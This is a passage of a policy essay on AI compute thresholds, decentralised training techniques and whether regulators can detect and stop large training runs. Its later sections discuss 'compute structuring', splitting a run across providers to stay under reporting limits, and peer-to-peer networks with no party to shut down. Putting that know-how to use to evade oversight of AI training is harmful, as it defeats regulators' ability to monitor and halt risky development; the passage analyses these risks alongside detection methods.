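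This answers the first half of the dilemma well, but a footnote to the article leaves the second half unresolved. The procedure also stops working once a test finds a dangerous ability, because raising the threshold after that would exempt smaller models that may have the same ability.

Until that happens, updating a threshold could keep it near the frontier. There are several ways to update it, and they require quite different things of a regulator.

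**A cost test.** California's SB 1047 began with a threshold of 10^26 operations alone. Its sponsors later added the condition that the compute must also have cost more than $100 million, which, as Hyperdimensional pointed out, raises the effective threshold automatically as prices fall. But the threshold would rise more slowly than the largest training runs grow. If $100 million buys 10^26 FLOP today and the compute a dollar buys grows 1.5-fold a year, it will buy 2.25 × 10^26 FLOP in two years, while the largest run, growing 4.6-fold a year, will be 21 times bigger. The test protects firms with small budgets, which was its purpose, but it requires officials to agree on a market price for computation, even for companies that own their chips and pay no rent. Nobody has had to do this yet, because neither California's cost test nor New York's ever took effect.

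Under Article 51 of the AI Act, in the text at ai-act-law.eu, the European Commission can change the 10^25 threshold by a delegated act, which does not require a new act of Parliament. It must do so when necessary for the threshold "to reflect the state of the art". The article gives algorithmic improvements and increased hardware efficiency as examples of relevant developments. On Ball's reasoning, better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold and more efficient hardware is a reason to raise it, so officials have to decide what the threshold is for before they change it.

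The Commission has been slow to use its power to change the threshold. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that an internal Commission note listed a review of the compute threshold among its priorities. Two months later, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had still not committed to a change, although experts and EU governments had asked for one and tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 in the following months. The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, but the changes that Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* describes are mainly about high-risk systems and do not include the threshold. As of December 2026, the threshold still appears to be 10^25.

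Raising the threshold once would not solve the problem for long. Erben and colleagues recommend that the Commission raise it to 10^26, but Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 24 models will exceed that figure by the end of 2026 and 47 by the end of 2027. Some of those will be old models that no longer need much attention, which eases the problem slightly.

Erben and colleagues expect further changes and suggest a review every six months. Compute is growing four- to fivefold a year, so each review would have to allow for a doubling before the next. They also want regulators to publish the range they expect future thresholds to fall in, because a training run takes months and a developer should not find halfway through that the rules have changed. This work requires permanent staff with technical expertise. The workload is hard to forecast, and Erben and colleagues' own projections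 of the number of models above 10^25, for dates between August 2025 and August 2026, range from 25 to 2,007.

California's yearly review of the definitions in SB 53 has not yet changed them, and its first recommendation is due by 1 January 2027. If California then raised its threshold and New York and Illinois did not, a developer could count as a frontier developer in those two states but not in California.

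Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that even frequent updates by experts would be enough, because updating the threshold cannot make up for progress that a count of training compute misses, such as gains from inference compute. This seems right, but the objection applies to counting compute at all, so moving the threshold would not resolve it.

A regulator could use a relative threshold instead of a fixed number, covering every model within some distance of the largest training run so far. In Kumar and Manning's version, officials would look up the largest run at set intervals, perhaps every three months, and cover any new model that used at least a tenth as much compute. In the last column of their forecast, the number of new models covered stays at about 15 a year, a workload an agency can plan for.

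The drawback is that one company's decision can move the threshold for everyone. Before Grok-3, the largest run with an estimate on Epoch AI's list was Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so a threshold set at a tenth of the largest run would have been 5 × 10^24. Epoch estimates Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26, which would have raised the threshold ninefold, to 4.6 × 10^25, at the next update. A developer in the middle of a 2 × 10^25 run would then have become exempt without changing its plans.

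Officials would also need to know the size of the largest training run, which its developer may want to keep private. Erben and colleagues worry that leading companies would time their disclosures to influence the threshold. They suggest basing the threshold on the trend across many frontier models instead of the single largest one, which would make it steadier and harder to manipulate. Neither the EU nor any of the three states has adopted a relative threshold.

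### Lowering the threshold to catch a set danger

Suppose tests show that a model trained with 10^26 FLOP can seriously help someone make a biological weapon, and a legislature wants the law to cover every later model with the same ability. After three years, the legislature would have to lower the threshold to 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP if efficiency improves threefold each year, or to 4.6 × 10^23 if it improves sixfold. These figures differ by a factor of eight, and the regulator would not know which was closer to correct. The efficiency estimates are also based on general performance at predicting text, and the compute needed for one dangerous skill might fall faster or more slowly.

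Erben and colleagues say that measuring efficiency gains by experiment is prohibitively expensive at the scale of frontier models. They ask whether enforcement authorities could fund targeted studies, in which researchers remove one improvement at a time and see how much worse the model gets. Such studies would narrow the range of estimates somewhat but could not predict the next jump in efficiency.

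A lower threshold would also cover many harmless models. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and a threshold of 3.7 × 10^24 would cover all of those and more. In May 2025 Epoch AI already knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23. The lower threshold would cover older models too, such as the original GPT-4, which used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP but was less capable than the model that caused the alarm. Erben and colleagues mention a possible remedy: adding a development date so that the lower figure applies only to newer models. The statute would then have one threshold for each period and a definition that is harder to apply, and it would still cover the newer harmless models.

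They would lower a threshold only as a last resort and would rather use other regulations to deal with the spread of older abilities, partly because the danger can change. An ability that is alarming when it first appears may matter less once defences have improved, and then the threshold need not fall as fast as the cost of reaching the ability. Officials would have to assess the danger directly to know whether that has happened, because a count of operations does not measure it.

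## How decentralised training works and how far it has got

Ball's two premises would hold even if developers trained every model in a single building. The title of his essay refers to a further change, which is that developers can now train one model on hardware in several places. This could also make large training runs harder for officials to find. His word "decentralized" covers two quite different activities.

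In multi-data-centre training, one company links a few large sites, usually with dedicated fibre, because it cannot get enough electricity in one place. Training over the internet pools machines that belong to many owners and have only ordinary connections. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) warn that policy debates often confuse the two. They reserve "decentralised" for training over the internet, such as that of INTELLECT-1, which the start-up Prime Intellect trained with outside contributors in 2024. They call a company's own multi-site training "distributed", and their example is OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The two methods share many algorithms but operate at very different scales.

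### Why chips exchange updates

Training a large model takes thousands of chips working at once. The simplest way to share the work is data parallelism, in which each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes a different part of the training data. Each group calculates a gradient from each batch of text. The gradient is a list of numbers, one per parameter, for how to change the model to reduce its errors. The groups then average their gradients and all make the same change. Without this exchange, the copies would become separate models.

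In a data centre, chips in the same server exchange hundreds of gigabytes a second and separate servers exchange tens of gigabytes a second, according to Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) in *Agora*. A home connection typically uploads about 60 megabits (7.5 megabytes) a second, which is thousands of times slower. Distance also adds delay, because data in fibre travels at only two-thirds of the speed of light, and every connection along the way adds more, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*.

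Hardware failures are another problem. In ordinary training, every group of chips must finish a step before any can start the next, so one broken chip can stop the whole run. Avraham and colleagues note that Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips and had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Meta could replace the hardware because it owned the cluster, but a project that depends on strangers' machines has to expect them to disappear without warning.

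Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates how long the exchanges would take over home connections for a model like DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. Each number in the gradient takes 32 bits, and each participant has to send one full set and receive another:

2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 716,000 seconds, or 8.3 days

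DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of 63 million, or about 235,000 batches. At one 8.3-day exchange per batch, communication would take about 5,300 years, which Epoch AI rounds to 5,000. Two changes shorten this to a time that a project could consider.

| How participants exchange updates | Number of exchanges | Time for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full 32-bit update after every batch | 235,000 | 8.3 days | About 5,300 years |
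| Full 32-bit update after every 500 batches | 470 | 8.3 days | About 10.7 years |
| 4-bit update after every 500 batches | 470 | 1 day | About 1.3 years |

These totals cover only communication time, not computation or any extra training needed to make up for lost quality. They also assume that every participant's machine can hold the whole model, whose parameters alone would take up about 2.7 terabytes at 32 bits each. Few people with a 60-megabit connection own a machine that can hold that much.

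### Exchanging updates less often

The method behind the second row of the table is DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023. All sites start with the same parameters. Each then trains alone on its own data for a set number of steps, up to about 500, and the sites compare how far their parameters have moved:

Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ_start − θ_m)

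Here M is the number of sites, θ_start the parameters they all began with, and θ_m the parameters that site m ended with. The system treats this average difference as a gradient and takes one large step from θ_start. The step includes momentum, which carries over part of the previous steps' direction, and this works much better than simply averaging the sites' parameters. Every site then starts again from the resulting parameters.

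DiLoCo differs mathematically from ordinary training, and its quality suffers as the number of sites grows. Epoch AI cites results in which going from one site to eight did as much harm as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. If each further eightfold increase in sites did the same harm, a run with 10,000 sites (about 8^4.4) would need 1.5^4.4, or about 6, times as much compute for the same result. This is a long way to extrapolate from eight sites, but if it is roughly right, a compute threshold would be stricter for decentralised runs than for ordinary ones, because a model trained this way would be less capable when it reached the threshold.

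The original DiLoCo sends the whole model in one burst. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the parameters into fragments and sends them in turn while the chips keep working. Epoch AI reports that Streaming DiLoCo with 4-bit updates needs about a hundredth of the bandwidth of ordinary data parallelism.

Streaming DiLoCo still makes fast sites wait for slow ones. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) removed the wait in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* by adding a central program that merges updates from whichever sites are ready. They tested it by simulating a cluster of 1.2 million chips, each of which failed about once a year, so a chip failed every 26 seconds. Ordinary training that could drop and re-add hardware did useful work 58% of the time, compared with 88% for training split into eight decoupled groups. A 5-billion-parameter model trained with the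 decoupled method under these conditions averaged 69.8% on text tests, compared with 69.7% for the ordinary method.

Removing the wait can make the model much worse if the program merges too early. In a smaller test with two kinds of chip, Douillard, Rush and colleagues let the program merge as soon as any one group of chips had reported. The average score on vision tests was 25.7%, compared with 37.6% when the program waited for all eight groups. Adding a short grace period, in which other groups could still join a merge, raised the score to 37.0% with no idle time.

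### Sending smaller updates

Participants can also shrink each update by using fewer bits per number or by sending only the largest changes. INTELLECT-1 used 8 bits per number, and some researchers have tried a single bit, though not yet at scale. Epoch AI estimates that 8-bit and 4-bit updates reduce the data sent by a factor of two to four, although going from 32 bits to 4 reduces it eightfold.

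In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 72 billion parameters using compressed updates and less frequent exchanges. They divided the updates into blocks of 4,096 numbers and kept the 64 largest in each block. Each number they kept took 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so a block took 896 bits instead of 131,072, about 146 times less. Participants also trained alone for 30 steps between exchanges. Together with the compression, this reduced total traffic about 4,400-fold compared with sending full updates at every step.

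An update this small leaves out more than 98% of the numbers. To limit the harm, each participant stores what it did not send and adds most of it to its next update, so a small change that keeps recurring is eventually sent. Epoch AI thinks such methods reduce quality only modestly, but developers have yet to test many of them at frontier scale or in combination.

### Splitting the model among machines

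In the methods described so far, every participant needs enough memory for the whole model. The company Pluralis Research avoids this by splitting the model across machines. A language model passes text through a series of layers, and in a Pluralis run each machine holds only a few of them. Each machine receives intermediate results from the one before it, does its part of the calculation and passes the results on. The gradients then travel back along the same route. People with ordinary graphics cards can therefore help train a model that is too large for any one of their cards.

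The machines now have to exchange data for every small portion of text, not just once per batch. In Pluralis's 8-billion-parameter model, each portion is 4,096 tokens, and the machines send 5,120 numbers per token, or 671 million bits in total. At 200 megabits a second, each transfer from one machine to the next takes more than three seconds.

Avraham and colleagues reduce this traffic about a hundredfold by building the model's layers so that the 5,120 numbers always follow a pattern that every machine knows in advance. The sender can then transmit a much shorter list, from which the receiver reconstructs the full one exactly. This restriction leaves the model with fewer parameters to learn with, but it did not make learning worse in tests on models with about 1 billion parameters.

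With this method, a slow connection holds back a large model less than a small one. Doubling a model's width (the number of values it keeps per token) doubles the data the machines exchange but quadruples the computation they do between exchanges. In 2024, Alexander Long of Pluralis could cite only a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way, with roughly a twofold slowdown (*Decentralized Training Looms*, 2024).

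### Reinforcement learning over slow connections

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out because much of the work is generating attempts at problems. A machine needs a copy of the model to do this, but only has to send back its attempts, which are mostly text. In asynchronous reinforcement learning, the machine does not wait for the latest version of the model, so its copy is often two to five updates old.

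Prime Intellect used this method in 2025 to train INTELLECT-2 from QwQ-32B, an existing 32-billion-parameter model. More than 800 machines contributed. Those that generated attempts used four times as much compute as those that updated the model, so about four-fifths of the computation could be done over slow connections. If post-training takes up a larger share of total compute, more of a training run will suit this approach.

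The effect of decentralised training on model quality is unclear. Kryś and colleagues cite later tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from. They do not know whether this was caused by the decentralised method or by flaws that affect reinforcement learning more generally. Prime Intellect trained the next model in the series, INTELLECT-3, on a larger scale but in a conventional cluster.

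### Runs over the internet

MMLU, in the table below, is a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%. The compute figures come from the formula 6 × N × D.

| Model | Parameters and tokens | Participants | Training compute | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion, 1 trillion | Up to 14 approved sites with 112 H100 chips | 6 × 10^22 FLOP | 32.7% on MMLU | Lidin and colleagues |
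| Consilience 40B (2025) | 40 billion, 1.2 trillion | Approved sites | 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP | 24.2% on MMLU | Lidin and colleagues |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion, 1.1 trillion | At least 70 in total, with at most 20 contributing to each update | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP | 67.1% on MMLU | Lidin and colleagues |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion, 500 billion | 330 machines, mostly consumer hardware | 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP | Prediction error close to that of a conventional run | Avraham and colleagues |

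Early models scored poorly on MMLU. Consilience, a project of the start-up Nous Research, did no better than guessing after its first run. Meta's LLaMA-2-7B, trained conventionally with about 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP, scored 41.7%, well above both Consilience and INTELLECT-1. On Epoch AI's general index of capability, however, INTELLECT-1 matches a conventional model of about the same date and compute.

Covenant-72B is a clear advance. It scored slightly higher on MMLU than LLaMA-2-70B (65.6%), which took about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP to train, and than the conventional model K2 (65.5%), which took 5.5 × 10^23. It did worse than both on some other tests, including one of common-sense reasoning. But LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, and by 2026 developers could train much better models with the same compute. The comparison is therefore good evidence that decentralised training works at this size, but weaker evidence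 of how far Covenant-72B is behind a model that a company could have trained in one data centre in 2026 with the same compute.

Anyone could join the Covenant run without approval, but each participant needed at least eight Nvidia B200 data-centre chips. A program called a validator chose which contributions to use. It tested each update on sample text to see whether it improved the model, and whether it helped more on the data assigned to that participant than on other data. The second test made it harder for participants to copy each other's work. Participants earned rewards through a blockchain called Bittensor.

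On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates in each round, and updates from 16.9 of them went into the model. If the rejected participants did as much computation as the others, an estimate of training compute based on chips and running time would be about 44% higher than one based on the finished model. For a run closer to a legal threshold, the definition of training compute would have to settle whether rejected work counts.

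Participants trained for 20 minutes and then exchanged updates for about 70 seconds, so the chips were computing 94.5% of the time, compared with 82% for INTELLECT-1. Lidin and colleagues report connection speeds of 500 megabits a second for downloads and 110 for uploads, which seem too slow for a 70-second exchange. A compressed update for 72 billion parameters is about 2 gigabytes, so collecting 19 of them at 500 megabits a second would take around ten minutes. The times would roughly fit if the speeds were in megabytes a second, which would make the connections eight times faster than the paper states.

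Pluralis-8B used far less compute but came closer to the popular idea of home computers training a model together. Over the 40-day run, machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. The run processed 63% as many tokens per unit of computing capacity as a conventional H100 cluster would have. Participants still needed a connection of about 200 megabits a second, and a central service run by Pluralis decided which machines to admit.

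0G Labs (2026), a blockchain company, has made a rival claim to the record. It announced in March that it had trained a 107-billion-parameter model in July 2025 with China Mobile's help, over connections of 1 gigabit a second. However, a model's size does not determine its training compute, and Epoch AI's December 2025 survey of the field did not list this model among the largest runs. 0G Labs has promised to train the model again in public and release the result.

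### Training across a company's own data centres

The leading companies were already training models across several sites before most of these projects began. Google used multiple data centres for its first Gemini model, according to Transformer, and Kryś and colleagues report that Gemini 1.5 and GPT-4.5 were also trained this way. The distances between the sites are not public.

Electricity is the main reason to split training across sites. The largest training runs of 2025 drew well over 100 megawatts, and forecasts for 2030 reach 5 gigawatts, about as much as New York City uses. Epoch AI has studied how a company could divide a 10-gigawatt run among ten 1-gigawatt sites. It separately estimates that a 1-gigawatt site could train a model with about 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Ten such sites might therefore reach 3 × 10^28 FLOP, 300 times the American threshold, before any losses from the distance between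 them.

Microsoft, Google and others are building gigawatt-scale data centres that connect to each other. Transformer quotes Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, as saying Microsoft had signed fibre contracts worth more than $10 billion to link its sites. Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could sustain about 3 × 10^20 FLOP per second. At that speed it would do all the computation used to train Covenant-72B in under half an hour and pass 10^26 FLOP in four days.

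Google DeepMind has shown that such training does not always need new cables. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that the company trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second, roughly what existing connections between data centres can provide. Training was over 20 times faster than it would have been with the conventional method on those links. In a simulation with eight data centres, the new method needed 0.84 gigabits a second and the conventional one 198. In the company's tests with real models, the new method scored 64.1% on average and the conventional one 64.4%. The 12-billion-parameter model is small by Google's standards, and the announcement does not give its training compute.

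The same method lets a company use chips as they become free. In one experiment, Douillard, Rush and colleagues started with 4 groups of chips and raised the number to 16 when extra capacity was available. This cut training time to 62% of what the original 4 groups needed, without a loss of quality. Ordinary data parallelism cut it only to 80%, because it lost time whenever the number of chips changed.

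Companies have not given up on enormous single sites, though. Transformer takes this as a sign that training over long distances is still much less efficient, although nobody outside the companies can say by how much. Decentralised training lets them build bigger models than one power supply would allow, but it does not make those models cheaper. The same few companies still do the training, which affects whether regulators can detect it.

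### How large internet runs could become

In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs over the internet had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year. Compute for frontier runs was growing more slowly, at fivefold a year, but was still about 1,000 times larger. If both rates continued, the gap would narrow fourfold each year. Epoch AI estimates that it would then close in five and a half years, and does not expect it to close this decade.

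Decentralised training is much closer to reaching a fixed compute threshold than to catching up with the frontier. The next table starts from Covenant-72B and assumes that frontier training runs were 1,000 times larger at the time.

| Date | Successor to Covenant-72B, growing 20-fold a year | Frontier run, growing fivefold a year | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP | 4.8 × 10^26 FLOP | 1,000 times |
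| March 2027 | 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP | 2.4 × 10^27 FLOP | 250 times |
| March 2028 | 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP | 1.2 × 10^28 FLOP | About 60 times |

On these assumptions, internet runs would pass the European threshold of 10^25 after just over a year and the American threshold of 10^26 after about 21 months, though they would still be far behind the frontier at both points. Even if they grew only as fast as frontier runs, they would pass 10^25 in under two years and 10^26 in a little over three. Such a run would raise the question of who its legal developer is.

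It is much less certain that anyone will assemble that much hardware. Epoch AI looks at two earlier projects to gauge the limits. The first is Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins. At its peak it reached 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP per second. Sustained for 100 days, that rate would come to 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is twice the European threshold and a fifth of the American one.

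That ceiling is probably too high for volunteers. Kryś and colleagues caution that simulating proteins is very different from training a model, so the raw speed does not carry over to training. If the same machines ran at 40% of their peak speed, which is normal in a data centre, 100 days of training would use 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, just short of the European threshold. Long puts the March 2020 peak at only 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP per second and describes it as temporary.

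The other comparison is Bitcoin, which pays people to run specialised machines. Those machines cannot train AI models, but they show how much investment a system of rewards can attract. Epoch AI values them at about $30 billion, enough to build a gigawatt-scale AI data centre and train a model with 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Long prefers to measure Bitcoin by its electricity use, which averaged about 17 gigawatts in 2022, and argues that decentralised networks could outgrow any single company. Cost seems the better measure here, because AI hardware costs far more per watt than Bitcoin machines.

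Epoch AI concludes from these two cases that networks could become 30 to 3,000 times faster and, with longer runs, train models with 50 to 5,000 times as much compute. (It gives the speed of Covenant's network as 9 × 10^17 FLOP per second, but this looks like a tenfold slip. The batch sizes in the Covenant paper imply about 8.5 × 10^16, which also fits the range of 30 to 3,000.) Epoch AI expects the rapid growth to last another three to six years, but at 20-fold a year, a 50-fold increase takes only 16 months and a 5,000-fold increase less than three years. Either the growth will slow or it will reach these limits sooner than Epoch AI suggests.

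The supply of chips would not be the first obstacle to larger runs. Covenant-72B used the work of about 160 B200s at a time. A run 20 times larger would need 3,200 for the same period, and one 400 times larger would need 64,000. Epoch AI counts the equivalent of 15.7 million H100s in the world, many of them idle part of the time. Each data centre holds less than 2% of the total.

Funding is the harder problem. Epoch AI expects that training over the internet will still be done by smaller firms, because large companies can afford data centres, which are more efficient. Kryś and colleagues estimate that the best-known start-ups in the field had raised about $145 million in total by mid-2025. Covenant's developers attracted fewer participants than they had planned for and had to lengthen the training schedule to reach their target number of tokens.

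On Epoch AI's trend, the largest decentralised training run would reach about 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP by December 2026. All four runs in the earlier table used far less. Pluralis-8B, the most recent, used about one-eighteenth as much compute as Covenant-72B, but it was meant to test consumer hardware, not to set a record. Because the trend tracks the largest run, it depends on very few projects, and a single well-funded one could catch up with it.

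## Whether regulators can still see the training

Ball's essay in Hyperdimensional adds an argument about enforcement to his two premises about cost and efficiency. A developer that trains a model at several sites can still add up its own operations, but officials may not notice that a large training run is taking place. The argument has four steps:

1. Officials find out about large training runs from the data centres that host them, because the rules require those facilities to identify and report big customers.
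2. Checking every customer would be too burdensome, so the duty applies only above a limit, and the limit is a quantity of computation.
3. A developer can divide one training run among several facilities.
4. A published limit therefore shows a developer that wants to avoid notice how much it can use at each facility.

Ball asked what would happen if "some other actor" used the method; he was not very worried about OpenAI or the other leading companies. In 2024 he did not know whether a run could span data centres with different owners, or different kinds of chip. INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B have since been trained across data centres with different owners, and Google DeepMind has combined different kinds of chip in tests. The third step is therefore better supported than when he wrote, although Covenant-72B still used about 200 times less compute than a run at the American threshold.

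### Know-your-customer rules

Know-your-customer rules come from finance, where banks must verify who their clients are and report suspicious transactions. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that the US government require something similar of companies that rent out computing power. These companies would keep records and report high-risk customers who use more than a set amount of compute. Officials would adjust that amount over time so that it covered frontier developers and few others, but a customer could still stay below it by dividing up its work.

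California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed, would have required compute providers to run know-your-customer (KYC) checks on customers who used enough computing resources "to train a covered model". Providers could not have applied this test from the number of chips rented alone, because it also depends on how long the chips run. At 40% of peak speed, 10,000 H100 chips would take about 290 days to pass 10^26 operations.

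In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule for American companies that rent out remote servers. The two main duties would be to verify the identity of foreign customers and to report foreign transactions that could result in a large AI model with capabilities useful for malicious cyber activity (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2024). The Secretary of Commerce would decide later which models counted, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*. Ball asked how a provider could know a model's potential capabilities before anyone had trained it, and expected the department to use a compute limit instead.

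He also thought the department would almost certainly finish the rule, but it does not appear to have done so. In AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, the entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* lists the proposal as not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. Arnold & Porter (2024) trace the identity checks to an executive order that President Trump issued in January 2021, and the AI reporting duty to President Biden's order of 2023. Trump has revoked Biden's order, but a presidential notice of March 2026 on GovInfo still lists the 2021 order, so the identity checks may have kept their legal basis.

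### The remote access rule of November 2026

The Commerce Department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), did finish a narrower rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026. Chinese companies could not legally buy the most advanced American chips, but, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains, they could apparently rent them in data centres elsewhere. The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips if the supplier knows that a data centre will use them to provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

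The limit is a hardware threshold, because it counts the combined speed of the chips a customer can use. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at the equivalent of about 750 H100s, a figure taken from TechCrunch. At 40% of peak speed, that many chips would take almost 13 months to perform 10^25 operations and more than ten years to perform 10^26.

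BIS has tried to prevent customers from dividing their work to stay under the limit. It counts access at a single data centre or across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes as facilities networked to share resources and workloads as a unified whole. Suppliers also have to ask foreign data centres about their customers. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that if a data centre will not or cannot provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a violation.

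The rule answers Ball's objection only for customers tied to the listed countries. A start-up in California or Britain with no such ties could rent far more than 750 chips without triggering it. It is also unclear whether sites with different owners count as "linked" when only a customer's training run connects them. Morrison Foerster suggest that companies comment on how BIS will add sites together.

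BIS may not have the legal authority for all of this. WilmerHale point out that BIS used to advise that its export rules did not cover providing computing capacity, and that it had supported a bill to extend its powers, the Remote Access Security Act. Congress has not passed that bill, but it may settle part of the question through the AI Overwatch Act, which also has provisions on remote access. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders have agreed to attach the AI Overwatch Act to the yearly defence bill.

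### What dividing a training run changes

SB 53 and the European AI Act count all the operations in a training run, wherever they take place. A company that performs 3 × 10^25 operations at each of four sites has used 1.2 × 10^26 and has the same duties as if it had used a single site. Ball's question about how many ways there are to split 10^26 operations therefore does not matter for a law with a compute threshold.

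Researchers use the term "compute structuring" for dividing computation to stay below a reporting threshold. Financial regulators use "structuring" for splitting cash deposits similarly. American banks have to report cash deposits above $10,000. Someone who makes several smaller deposits owes just as much income tax, but the tax office is less likely to notice the income. US law makes it a crime to structure deposits to avoid the report, and a legislature could do the same for compute.

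Decentralised training mainly weakens hardware thresholds and the other ways of finding a developer that does not report. It has less effect on compute thresholds, although the title of Ball's essay refers to their fall. The exception is when separate companies each do part of the training, as in the earlier European example of a model that a second company improves, because the law may not add their shares together.

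A lower hardware threshold is harder to avoid but covers more people. *How to Catch a GPU*, a 2026 review of proposals for international AI agreements, lists three that would regulate clusters above 16 H100s, 10^17 FLOP per second and 10^18 FLOP per second, respectively. At the H100's peak speed, the last two limits are about 100 and 1,000 chips. Ball notes that most universities have a few hundred AI chips at best, so the two lower limits could cover many universities that are nowhere near training a frontier model.

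### Compute structuring and detection

Kryś and colleagues describe compute structuring as splitting a training run into smaller workloads that different cloud providers run in parallel. Methods such as DiLoCo make this more practical because the sites exchange data less often. Providers might still detect it from how much data a customer's machines exchange and which addresses they connect to, but only by sharing information. In 2025 Kryś and colleagues thought work on know-your-customer schemes and workload monitoring was progressing too slowly to address the risk, though they were uncertain how likely anyone was to try compute structuring.

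*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) also attributes the difficulty to the number of providers. One company can fairly easily spot a training run divided among its own data centres because it has all the records, whereas several companies would have to combine theirs. If the limit were well chosen, a developer would have to split a run among more than ten providers to stay below it, and that number would increase as training runs grew.

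That reassurance applies to developers trying to keep up with the frontier. A developer that only wants an existing ability needs less compute as algorithms improve. If a run needs ten providers today and training becomes three times as efficient each year, a run for the same ability would need four providers next year and two the year after, unless officials lowered the limit.

Sharing records also helps only if each provider knows which customers are training models. Seferis and Fist argued in 2025 that officials could probably detect compute structuring. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) responds that this defence fails if customers can disguise training as other work. But physics limits how well they can disguise it, because adjusting a model's parameters takes extra operations and therefore extra energy.

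*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a method for detecting a large training run from a facility's electricity use. The method allows a false-alarm rate of 1%, so an office that checked 1,000 facilities with no such run would get about ten false alarms per round of checks. The researchers set the alarm level with simulated data. A real inspector would need records from working data centres, such as those from periods when the centres were known to be doing no training.

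### Shutting a run down

Detection is of limited use if officials cannot act on it. Kryś and colleagues call the ability to stop the training or use of a model "shutdownability". The release of open-weight models already reduces it, since nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. But running a powerful model for many users still takes expensive hardware, usually in large clusters, and officials can give orders to the clusters' owners.

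A peer-to-peer network might not have such an owner. Its machines coordinate directly with each other, and if some drop out, the others carry on and accept replacements. Kryś and colleagues warn that such a network could train or run a model with no obvious party to hold accountable and no obvious place to intervene.

They also note that no training project was fully decentralised in 2025, though some aimed to be. The largest projects of 2026 still had central parts. Pluralis decided which machines could join its run, and Covenant-72B depended on a validator to choose which updates to use, so officials who wanted to stop either run would have had someone to contact.

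### Heim and Pilz's reply

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study compute governance, told Transformer in 2025 that fears about decentralised training were overstated. Only around a dozen companies owned enough data centre capacity to train a frontier model, even if they combined several sites. Governments could track these companies' chip purchases wherever the chips were installed. Cloud providers already collected data on what their customers used, and a government programme could combine it to catch a customer that split its work among providers. A secret project would also need large buildings and fibre cables, which are hard to hide.

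Their point about ownership is the strongest, because dividing a training run does not reduce the number of chips it needs. Kryś and colleagues agree that having a lot of compute will remain an advantage, and they expect the large companies to adopt any useful method smaller groups develop.

The point about cables is weaker now, because Google DeepMind's later training run across four regions needed only the kind of link that data centres already have. Frontier models are much larger than the one in that test, so they may still need new cables, but officials can no longer rely on construction work to reveal every multi-region training run.

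The evidence on purchases is mixed. In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of advanced chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports a claim from Senator Mike Rounds's office that at least eight Chinese smuggling networks had each handled transactions above $100 million. Investigators did find these alleged cases, but if the charges are right, officials lost track of very large quantities of chips for a time. Regulators need more than a record of the first sale if the buyer can pass the chips on.

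Heim and Pilz also argued that training runs would become harder to hide as they grew. As with the number of cloud providers, this holds for runs at the frontier but not for runs that reproduce older abilities. The Transformer article cautions that reinforcement learning needs less communication between chips and could remove the need for large sites or new cables.

### Three kinds of developer

How much Ball's argument matters depends on who is doing the training.

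Decentralised training barely affects oversight of a large laboratory that follows the law, as Ball himself accepts. Such a laboratory may train a model at five sites because no single one has enough electricity, but it knows the total compute it used and has to report it where the law requires. Officials would also find the laboratory easily without a report.

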